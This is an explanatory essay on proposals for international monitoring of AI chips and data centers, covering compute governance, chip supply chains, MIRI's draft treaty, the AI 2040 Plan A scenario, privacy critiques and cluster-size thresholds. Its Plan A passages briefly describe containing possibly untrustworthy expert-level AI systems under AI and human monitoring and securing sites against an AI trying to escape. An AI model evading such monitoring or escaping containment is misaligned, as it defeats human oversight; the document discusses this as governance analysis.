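# International Monitoring of AI Chips and Data Centers

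## AI chips, data centers and why they are a target for regulation

International monitoring of AI chips is a proposed form of arms control. Member states would declare their most powerful AI hardware, gather it into known data centers and open those buildings to inspectors from other states or from an international body. Each state could then check whether the others were following agreed limits on AI development. No such regime exists as of late 2026, but some governments already restrict chip exports, and inspectors have monitored nuclear material for decades. The proposals focus on hardware because the largest AI systems need enormous amounts of it, and because nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a file.

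### Chips, training runs and data centers

An AI chip is a processor that carries out huge numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time, which is most of the computation an AI model requires. Nvidia's H100 is the standard example, and Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same job. Gaming graphics cards do similar arithmetic but pass data to one another more slowly, and Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, used this difference to distinguish them from AI chips.

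Those links matter in training because the chips have to exchange results throughout. During training, a model processes large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the trained model, such as when a chatbot answers a question. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) estimates that a single copy of a model might need only a few dozen chips for inference. But popular models run in so many copies that inference takes up most AI compute. The paper cites company estimates, now several years old, that range from 60% at Google to 90% at Amazon's cloud business.

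Most chips that run AI models can also train them, according to the *Summary* of verification work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors an international halt to advanced AI development. This is awkward for a regulator, because inspecting the chips cannot show whether a government is telling the truth when it says they are used only to answer customers' questions.

Large-scale training and inference both take place in data centers, industrial buildings full of servers with the power supply and cooling to match. Sastry and colleagues took as an example an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s. At eight chips and 10.2 kilowatts per server, the servers alone draw more than 25 megawatts. That was a big installation at the time. By late 2025 Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, had over 600 megawatts of computing equipment,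 on the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research institute that compiles figures on AI hardware, and most of the current numbers below come from it.)

### FLOP and H100-equivalents

A FLOP, the unit of computing work, is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. An H100 chip can perform 1,979 trillion FLOP per second when it works with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format.

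Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 chip manages 1,299 trillion operations per second in the same format, so the roughly 700,000 of them at Project Rainier come to

$$700{,}000 \times \frac{1{,}299}{1{,}979} \approx 460{,}000 \text{ H100-equivalents.}$$

Epoch AI gives 470,000, and the gap is no bigger than the rounding in the chip count.

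The number of H100-equivalents assigned to a chip can depend on the number format used. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 runs at about half its 8-bit speed, close to $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, and some calculations of treaty limits start from that figure. Two papers can therefore give figures for the same chips that differ by a factor of two. The conversion also relies on manufacturers' stated speeds and leaves out memory and chip-to-chip links, so a chip with poor links is less useful for training than its rating implies.

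### Four properties of compute

Tim Hwang drew attention to computing power as a way to influence AI in 2018, and Shavit's paper of March 2023 turned the idea into a design for a verification system. Shavit asked how rival governments could check each other's compliance with rules on AI training. His precedent was the International Atomic Energy Agency. The same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, and the agency's inspectors check which one a country is making. Under Shavit's design, chips would log traces of their activity, data center owners would keep records that explain those traces, and an international consortium would maintain a directory of who owns each chip.

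In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, argued that compute is easier to govern than any other input to AI because it can be detected and measured, people can be denied access to it, and its supply chain is concentrated. They disagreed about which policies, if any, would be desirable.

Regulating chips and data centers matters only if AI developers need large amounts of compute. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, puts this need first in its version of the list. The evidence is strong for the most capable general models. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, and developers paid for that growth because larger training runs kept producing better models. The claim is weaker for narrow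 systems. Sastry and colleagues concede that some specialized models could be dangerous with little compute, and that better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given ability requires.

Large concentrations of AI chips are detectable because they leave physical traces. A big AI data center covers several football fields, can cost billions of dollars, and needs permits and an allocation of power from the grid. But Sastry and colleagues note that an owner might put the chips underground or inside another industrial plant, and that developers might learn to spread one training run over many smaller sites. Finding a data center also does not reveal which models run in it.

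AI chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if need be by disconnecting it. A chip running one job also cannot run another at the same time. By contrast, once somebody publishes an algorithm or leaks a model's weights, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

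Computing power is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, and each type of chip has a measurable speed, memory and link bandwidth. Talent is harder to measure, and the closest available metric is something like a researcher's citation record. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, relied on compute being quantifiable when it required developers to report any training run above $10^{26}$ operations. Such a threshold measures the computation used to train a model, which is only a proxy for the model's abilities.

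Sastry and colleagues graded the inputs to AI on all four properties. They rated compute high on every one, and data, algorithms and talent high on none. These grades are their judgment, and they apply to compute in large quantities. A few dozen chips are as easy to count as a hundred thousand, but far harder to detect.

### From the designer to the data center

Chips will remain countable and excludable because they are physical objects, but the fourth property, the current concentration of the supply chain, could change if new producers appeared.

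Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers the five largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei, which together account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. The four American firms don't own the factories (fabs) that make these chips. They nearly always send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which Epoch AI estimates has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. Fabs print circuits onto silicon wafers, and the most advanced circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes.

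The four American designers of AI chips took only about 12% of advanced wafer output in 2025. The rest went into phones, PCs, networking equipment and similar products, so an inspector at a fab would have to pick out the AI wafers from a much larger number of others.

The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked dies that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it running. The three makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the same four designers consumed nearly all the supply in the second half of 2025, that all three makers had effectively sold out, and that the industry expects the shortage to last through 2027. Memory's share of an AI chip's component cost had by then grown to about two-thirds.

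A packaging plant then joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon, with denser wiring than ordinary packaging can achieve. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS. CoWoS capacity grew from 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. The four designers used more than 90% of that capacity in 2025, according to one of Epoch AI's estimates. The explorer's figure for their share is 80 to 85% after the expansion.

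Packaging is one of the tightest bottlenecks in the production of leading AI chips. Shavit had expected the steps after the fab to be less of a bottleneck, because more facilities can cut and package wafers. AI chips are also easier to count at packaging than at the fab, since few other chips go through this kind of packaging or use high-bandwidth memory. Packaging happens about eight weeks before shipment, so a count there would give a monitor that much notice of new supply.

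Server builders such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro mount the packaged chips on boards and add processors, cooling and network connections. More firms can do this than can make the chips. Epoch AI's component figures do not cover this step.

The finished servers mostly go to a few very large buyers. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But the companies that use the chips don't always own them. OpenAI rents its compute, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. An inspector would find almost no chips at either developer and would have to go to the companies they rent from.

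MIRI recommends that monitors focus mainly on chips and secondarily on data centers. Many data centers never train an AI model, and the bottlenecks in chip production are easier to secure than thousands of buildings.

### Three tasks, and what happens if one is missing

Following new chips is only part of the work. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any place with enough capacity to break an agreement has to be under control, and they derive three tasks from it:

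- keep new chips from going astray, so that every chip that matters travels from the factory into a monitored facility (a declared data center that is open to checks);
- find existing chips that their owners have hidden, and bring them into such a facility or dismantle them;
- prevent misuse of the chips that are already under control.

The division is useful because a regime can do two of these well and still fail. For example, a regime could have a perfect inventory, with every chip, old and new, in a declared building, but no way to check how the chips are used. Inspectors could then count every chip without knowing whether any of them was training a forbidden model. Shavit observes that harmful and beneficial training need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

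If a regime did not track chip production, factories would keep supplying undeclared compute and the search for it would never end, even if the regime supervised declared facilities perfectly and had found every chip hidden at the outset. The problem would become serious quickly. Epoch AI points out that production has grown so fast that the last two years of shipments make up most of the compute in existence, even assuming no chip ever wears out.

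States would declare most existing chips when they join the agreement. A state could break the agreement using chips it didn't declare, if together they exceed the compute threshold, and neither counting chips at the factory nor putting cameras in declared data centers would detect this. Shavit listed this as a limit of his own scheme in 2023. Companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by then, and have now sold millions. Many of the chips sold by 2023 lacked the security features he wanted, and some may have been impossible for any government to locate.

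The tasks also affect one another. If every new chip is accounted for, the search for hidden chips can be limited to the period when states enter the agreement, as Koopmanschap and Barten assume. Old chips that remain hidden would still pose a risk. While production keeps growing, a stock hidden in 2026 becomes less important every year relative to the total. If the agreement capped production, that stock would retain its relative importance for as long as the chips worked.

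Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight published proposals by task and found that the proposals focus mostly on preventing misuse, and less on tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They think finding hidden chips is the most likely of the three tasks to fail as violations require less compute. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility for AI chips. It leaves out consumer graphics cards, legal and commercial obstacles, and how other states would respond after catching a violator.

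## What it means to place chips in monitored facilities

Every chip that a regime counts at the factory or finds in a warehouse has to end up in a monitored facility. This step, called consolidation, brings a state's AI chips into few enough facilities for foreign inspectors to cover and gives the inspectors a continuing right of entry.

Placing chips in monitored facilities probably wouldn't require moving most of the world's AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft treaty built on this kind of consolidation. Under the treaty, a large data center could stay where it is and remain privately owned, as long as it accepted monitoring. Small clusters might have to move to a larger facility, and their owners would then use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

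### How it differs from weaker measures

A chip registry records each chip's identity and owner. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed one as an early step toward international control, with a unique ID for every state-of-the-art chip. A registry helps a monitor notice missing chips, but it doesn't require the owner to keep chips in a particular place or to let monitors in.

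Reporting by cloud companies covers how chips are used as well as who owns them. When Belfield wrote, American companies had to tell the US government about large data centers, the biggest training runs and large computing jobs for foreign customers. Because companies send such reports to their own government, a Chinese official reading them would have to trust both the company and the government. A government that ran its own data center, with no outside customers, could leave it out of the reports.

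Remote monitoring would leave chips where they are and monitor them through built-in security features. Scher and colleagues accept that this would make consolidation unnecessary if it worked. However, they adopt a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and co-authors that it would take two to five years to develop features able to withstand a competent state that would cheat but fears getting caught. More than a year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress. Owners of chips already in use could also decline to install the new firmware. For now, the only alternative to consolidation they see is destroying the existing chips.

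### A university cluster, a military data center and a gaming PC

Scher and colleagues set the lower limit for consolidation at 16 H100-equivalents, which MIRI compares to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The limit applies to chips that are in the same building, connect over fast links or work together on one job.

A lab with two servers of eight H100s each has exactly 16 chips, so the agreement doesn't cover them. If it buys a third server for the same building, all 24 chips are covered. Moving one server to another building on campus wouldn't change that, because the draft forbids splitting a cluster to get below the limit. The lab could open its machine room to inspectors, but it would more likely have to move the servers to a larger facility, since the draft also requires each state to keep the number of sites low enough to monitor.

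The draft's article on consolidation applies to every such cluster in a state's jurisdiction, including those run by the armed forces. A defense ministry would therefore have to declare where its AI data center is and how many chips it holds, and admit inspectors who answer to a rival power. Scher and colleagues included some protections for secret information. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of a training site, and they could see sensitive training data, including classified data, only under supervision and with each access logged. Under the draft, states would also keep AI chips apart from other computers, which might let a ministry keep foreign inspectors away from its other systems.

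Militaries would dislike having their chips monitored. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* lists the inspection of military-linked infrastructure among the questions that a shared fear of AI does not settle. But exempting military facilities would be worse for the regime than an awkward negotiation, because a state could then carry out any training run it liked in one of them.

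A single gaming PC falls far below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so it would take between 48 and 160 PCs to reach the limit. But the draft counts hardware that people could repurpose for AI, and it counts chips in the same building together, so an esports hall with 200 gaming PCs would be over the limit on a literal reading. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex that nobody has written yet, and the annex could exclude the hall. Still, the example shows that a rule based on total capacity needs some further test of what the machines are for.

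### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025, and it appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI. All four authors work at MIRI. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

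The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, which would act by consensus. Other countries would join, and some might later get a council seat. A Coalition Technical Body would do the day-to-day work, but either the United States or China could veto its decisions. The council would also approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of suspected sites. If these approvals also require consensus, as the wording suggests, either country could block inspections on its own territory. To compensate for this, the draft would have both countries run their own intelligence efforts alongside the joint ones.

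Taiwan's disputed status complicates any treaty because the supply of AI chips depends on TSMC, a Taiwanese company. Scher and colleagues suggest following a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States.

Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each state would submit a register of its clusters above the limit. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Each state would update its register at least every 90 days.

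The consolidation would also have to be finished in the same 120 days. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to locate the largest data centers in days or weeks, since most are already publicly known. They concede that moving smaller clusters could take longer, because the receiving facilities might first have to build more space. That makes the deadline look optimistic. They mention a staged version in which sites with over 100,000 H100-equivalents would come first, within ten days, and those with over 10,000 in the next thirty, but this would give the owners of small clusters more time to hide them.

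Once chips are in a declared facility, moving them again requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, which stops a state from reporting chips as broken and using them elsewhere. The facilities must also be easy to reach, and the draft suggests that inspectors should be able to get to any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with international flights.

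Arms control has precedents for most of this. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared arms, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. Unlike missile silos, though, data centers have paying customers. The U.S. government might have to seize some chips and compensate their owners, and Scher and colleagues suggest eminent domain as the legal route.

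The draft would consolidate chips in a few known places both to allow inspection and to make the chips easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. Scher and colleagues hope this would deter violations. A government deciding whether to sign would notice that signing would make its own data centers easier to attack.

The treaty leaves the most room for using models that already exist. A company could go on selling access to today's chatbots from a monitored facility. New training is subject to limits by size:

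- Training runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP need no permission.
- Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, a developer must hand over its code and give supervised access to its data in advance, and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, must each approve the run in writing.
- Runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP are forbidden. For further training of a model that predates the agreement, the ceiling is $10^{23}$ FLOP.

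The top limit is about a third of the computing power that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so newly trained models would be smaller than many that people use now. The technical body could grant exceptions, even to the top limit, for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

These limits would weaken as researchers found ways to do more with less compute. The draft therefore also restricts research that would advance AI toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, which extends the agreement well beyond data centers. To check compliance, governments would interview AI researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

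### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 2026). In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, a year-by-year story of what it thinks governments should do instead. In its recommended course, Plan A, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

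The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explained its design in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The deal begins in the late 2020s, after a series of alarming AI systems convinces the US government that it would lose to China if it slowed down alone. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then locate the existing ones, and the plan assumes that they can trace nearly all of them.

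All these chips go to licensed data centers called whitesites. Auditors from each country may enter the other's sites to check that monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. Chip factories, chip buyers and data center operators must register with their government and submit to inspections, and anyone who resells chips needs permission. The sites must also be very secure against cyberattack, which would protect their models from theft and contain any AI system that tried to escape.

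In Plan A, other countries join later. Alexander describes them as observers who sort of vote. They follow the rules and in return get data centers on their own territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. MIRI's draft seeks wider membership from the start because MIRI expects a two-country deal to fail once a company elsewhere catches up. That risk matters less in Plan A because no other country is supposed to have enough chips to do much.

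Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models at the whitesites, below a ceiling on capabilities. Both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. They move quickly in the early 2030s, then stop in the middle of the decade at systems about as able as the best human experts, and put those systems to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. The plan relies on containment and doesn't assume that the expert-level systems are trustworthy. AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything these systems do and pass anything suspicious to human monitors. Alexander says this containment would not hold a superintelligence.

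Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the aim as a "verified slowdown", with several companies in several countries advancing slowly. The proposed sequence had changed by August 2026, when Kokotajlo thought the United States should regulate its own industry first and then invite China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. He argued that Chinese progress builds largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. The first step would be easier because it needs no treaty, but until China agreed to match it, the United States would be regulating its own industry without foreign auditors.

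### Belfield's earlier design

In September 2024 Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed a more gradual approach that starts with national law. Governments would first require AI developers to assess the risks of their largest training runs, and data centers to supply anonymized reports on how customers use the chips. An International AI Agency, modeled on the IAEA, would then align the national rules and monitor compliance. Like the IAEA, it would both spread the benefits of the technology and guard against misuse. It would start by testing AI models and try out audits and inspections of data centers only in its last phase.

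The Secure Chips Agreement would pressure countries to regulate by allowing them to import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. It corresponds to the NPT and builds on existing export controls. Belfield argues that this could work better for chips than for nuclear goods. Each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in AI chip production have only one to three.

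Chips could stay where they are under these two institutions. The agency would know who owns them and might inspect some of the buildings, but nobody would have to gather chips into fewer places. By the definition used here, that is a registry with inspections rather than consolidation. The same paper comes closer to consolidation only in a separate proposal for a joint project of the United States, its allies and AI companies, which could concentrate the largest training runs at highly secure sites.

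Scher and colleagues and the AI Futures Project make China a co-founder with its own inspectors, while Belfield starts with a coalition of American allies and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of the joint project. His approach requires much less trust at first, but it gives China no assurance about what American companies are doing. It also relied on national rules that were new in 2024, and the American order behind some of them ended in January 2025.

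### Halt or controlled advance

MIRI's draft and Plan A both require governments to find the chips, put them in declared buildings and let the other side in. Because this physical work is much the same under either plan, two governments could begin consolidating chips before they agreed on what the chips may be used for. They would have to settle that eventually, and people who share the same fears about AI disagree about it.

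A halt is simpler to run than a controlled advance. Its central rule is a numerical limit, and a training run is either above or below it. Facilities that only run old models could also use slower links between their chips, which would make large-scale training difficult even if the owner wanted to do it. A controlled advance requires someone to decide repeatedly which new methods are safe enough and when to raise the limit, and companies with billions at stake will argue for the more permissive interpretation each time.

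In Plan A's scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way in 2031 to build AI systems that keep learning on the job. Such systems would be very valuable, but they could pick up new abilities after release, and regulators depend on studying a model before it is released. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The dispute goes up to the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout until Xi Jinping agrees to a mutual ban. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is not a procedure. It argues that an agreement between equals should narrow what they can fight about, and that few governments would expose their economies to a rival without knowing how disputes would be settled. A Plan A co-author replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, and that transparency without a formal procedure would still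 improve on the present situation. He also invited better ideas.

But MIRI's halt needs judgment too. Somebody has to maintain the list of approved methods, grant the exceptions for medicine and self-driving cars, and decide which research counts as dangerous. The difference is what happens when the two powers can't agree. Under MIRI's draft, either inspector can block a medium-sized training run. In the Chinese company's case, the disputed method would apparently have stayed legal until both presidents agreed to ban it. Deadlock under MIRI's draft is less safe when the rules have to get stricter. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. If research restrictions failed to stop that, the training limits would have to come down. The director of the technical body could lower them unilaterally for thirty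 days, but after that either government could let the change lapse.

Chip use is also easier to supervise under a halt, because inspectors mainly have to look for forbidden training as long as no dangerous model exists. Scher and colleagues point out that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, inspectors also have to control inference, which requires more intrusive checks. Plan A calls for deliberately creating very capable models, so it would require these checks.

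The main worry about a halt is that it might collapse. An election or a death can replace the leader who signed, the balance of power can shift, and verification can get harder as chips and algorithms improve. After a collapse, the world might go through the dangerous part of AI development as fast as it would have without an agreement, having gained little from the delay. This is Alexander's first argument against going too slowly. START I and its successor lasted a few decades before New START was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. He adds that a state with even a small hidden stock of chips could eventually develop dangerous AI on its own, though he thinks this is more than a decade away. He argues that the signatories should get what they want from the agreement before then.

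These are good reasons to expect any agreement to be temporary, but a controlled advance could also collapse. Both countries would then have much more capable models than they do today, and more chips if production had continued, so the race would resume at a more advanced stage. The outcome would then depend on how much the extra years of research had achieved. The AI Futures Project expects a great deal of progress, because enormous numbers of expert-level AI systems would be doing alignment research. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem and it may be impossible to trust the systems that can.

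A blunter objection is that governments would never accept a halt. Scher and colleagues agree that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to do so. Some people who think a halt would be wise still expect governments to ban private research and continue their own. More cynically, they point out that most leaders are over fifty, and that some might take a considerable risk with everyone's future for a technology that could cure whatever would otherwise kill them. The usual answer is that ordinary people wouldn't accept a 5% chance of destroying the world in exchange for a better life.

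I don't think political feasibility clearly favors Plan A, though.

If secret government projects would undermine a halt, they would also undermine a controlled advance, which depends on the same consolidation. Friedman notes that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions the United States is least likely to make. *Is it Actually a Deal?* expresses doubt that China would want the deal either. China is perhaps eight months behind in AI but ahead in batteries, robots and electricity, and as a confident rising power it may see no need for such an invasive treaty.

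The two camps are closer than this suggests. The scenario includes a long halt, called Plan S, as an alternative. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the authors called it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". A participant in the same discussion proposed a compromise that would heavily restrict the supply of compute but let research on algorithms continue, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another possibility is a short halt to prepare for a controlled advance, which would also begin with consolidation.

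### General-purpose chips and civil liberties

The nuclear comparison is weak because AI chips have far more uses than enriched uranium, which has only a few and which hardly anyone needs at home or in the office. The same chip can switch within minutes between running a chatbot, a drug search, a weather forecast and a military program. Inspecting chips could also expose more private information than measuring uranium does, since an inspector who can see everything a chip computes might learn what millions of people have asked a chatbot.

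After Plan A came out, several critics called its chip rules an Orwellian dystopia or a global panopticon. The most specific objection, in *Is it Actually a Deal?*, is that Plan A would let governments read what passes through the monitored chips as plain text. The plan offers consumers "zero data retention", under which companies don't store what users type, but guarantees it for at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million would have a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have none. At those caps, full protection would cover about one-millionth of the compute. Most of the economy is expected to run on AI by then, so the monitors could see into nearly everything. The critique adds that either government could keep the monitoring and quietly drop the privacy rules, because nothing in the plan binds them to those rules.

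Alexander answers the charge of surveillance in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* by comparing the chip rules with American law on controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories that make these drugs and pharmacies that sell them must register with the government and submit to inspections. Each sale goes into a database that doctors across the state can consult. The system annoys doctors and patients and sometimes contributes to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14 and few people would call the result tyranny. He expects chip factories to be easier to regulate than drug factories because there are fewer of them and they belong to bigger companies.

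His rough guesses are that chip prices would rise by a few percent and that the AI chip industry would go from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th for regulatory burden. His better evidence is that almost nobody noticed when the Trump administration introduced similar rules in January 2026, including identity checks on chip buyers and their customers.

The comparison works well for the rules on who may make, buy and house AI chips, but less well for monitoring what the chips do. A pharmacy database records purchases, while a record of someone's conversations with an AI system could reveal far more. Alexander argues that people have already lost this privacy. He cites a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026. Months earlier, about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether to report the shooter's ChatGPT use to the police. The case shows that companies can read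 such conversations, but giving two governments technical access could still reduce privacy further.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse central data centers, monitored training and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and shared international control. Because their draft tries to prevent dangerous models from existing, it would require less examination of ordinary AI use than Plan A, but it limits what scientists may study and publish.

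Alexander concedes that Plan A would limit freedom in some ways. Its rules don't cover ordinary phones and laptops, but if production of consumer hardware roughly doubled, there might be enough for someone to train a dangerous model in secret. Governments might then have to cap and tax this hardware until manufacturers redesigned their chips so that they couldn't train AI. At present growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

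The larger drawback is that Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Developers publish the weights of these models so that anyone can run them on their own hardware. Nobody would search private computers for the old ones. Alexander suspects that open-weight models may disappear anyway, because companies may not give away something that costs $10 billion to train. But the ban would make the privacy problem worse, since people who wanted the best AI would have to use a monitored data center.

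Plan A tries to compensate by requiring companies to publish their algorithms, so that any firm with enough compute could build a comparable model. The AI Futures Project predicts that about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035. Alexander is less hopeful, because a government could adopt the ban without the publishing requirement. One of the scenario's authors replied that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban and with much more of the world's AI use under zero data retention.

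## How much computing power can safely stay outside

MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, and Plan A would exempt ordinary phones and laptops. Whether that is safe depends on how long it would take to train a dangerous model on such hardware. With 2025 methods, training a model to match the largest ones would take centuries on a cluster of the permitted size, but that time shrinks quickly as methods improve.

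### A limit on runs and a limit on speed

A training limit caps the total computation in a training run, measured in FLOP. Inspectors can enforce it inside a monitored facility, but they can't see runs on unmonitored chips. A cluster limit therefore caps the speed of an unmonitored cluster, measured in FLOP per second, so that a forbidden run there would take impractically long.

An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. In training it might achieve half of that, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A year has about $3.15 \times 10^{7}$ seconds, so in one year 16 H100s perform

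$$16 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP.}$$

A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, would therefore take about four years. A run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs in late 2025, would take about 2,000 years.

Scher and colleagues estimate that $10^{24}$ FLOP would take two years, because they assume 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed. Their figure is better for a regulator, since developers can train in 8-bit and the draft counts every 8-bit operation in full. They say only that two years would be "somewhat impractical".

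The cluster limit does much less to enforce the lower threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP, above which a developer needs permission. Sixteen H100s can reach that threshold in one to two weeks. A lab with a cluster within the limit could therefore train models well into the range that requires approval without telling anyone, and only the law and the risk of an informant would deter it.

### Why MIRI set the limits so low

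MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but developers only find that out after training, when it may be too late. They can, however, estimate a run's FLOP before it starts. But nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the known scaling laws don't provide this number. The laws predict how a model's error at predicting text falls as training compute grows, but not which abilities appear at a given error, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

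Given this uncertainty, MIRI set the ceiling slightly below the computing power used to train some strong 2025 models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP). A training run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars. MIRI guesses that an agreement would take one to two years to come into force, and the low ceiling leaves some room for algorithms to improve before then.

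The lower threshold is high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. Supervised runs between the two thresholds would also show monitors whether algorithms were still improving. If new models in this range became more capable at the same FLOP, the monitors could lower the limits.

Existing laws set much higher thresholds. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists $10^{25}$ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and $10^{26}$ in California's SB 53. Crossing either threshold triggers duties such as safety testing or incident reports but does not forbid the training run. Such thresholds come under pressure to rise as more models cross them. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that the number of models above $10^{26}$ FLOP would grow from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. But a ceiling meant to prevent dangerous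 models has to fall as algorithms improve, because the same capabilities then take less computing power.

The 16-chip limit is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals owned that many. A lower limit would slow illegal runs further, but it would affect more people, and small clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to eight.

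The cost argument will weaken over time. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30% a year. At that rate, computing power equal to 16 H100s would cost about $84,000 after five years.

### The objection that 16 chips is too few

One reader of the draft objected online that the limit is needlessly strict. The reader argued that if the largest training runs of 2025 hadn't caused a catastrophe, there is no need to guard against a cluster that would take 2,000 years to repeat one of those runs. Making the frontier take 50 years to reach would be enough, on this view. That permits about 64 H100s, allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

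MIRI replied that the disagreement is mostly about which training run to prevent. The objection starts from $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, while MIRI starts from $10^{24}$, which is 500 times smaller. The objector's standard of 50 years and a tenfold improvement would permit only about an eighth of one H100 if applied to MIRI's ceiling. A limit of 16 chips is therefore strict if the aim is to keep people from repeating the largest existing runs, but lenient if no one should use more than $10^{24}$ FLOP.

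The premise that frontier models are safe enough has also become harder to defend. In 2026 the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears that people could use it for hacking and terrorism, and Anthropic had to add safeguards before releasing it again. But the ban is far from showing that a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP would be dangerous. MIRI says it isn't committed to its numbers.

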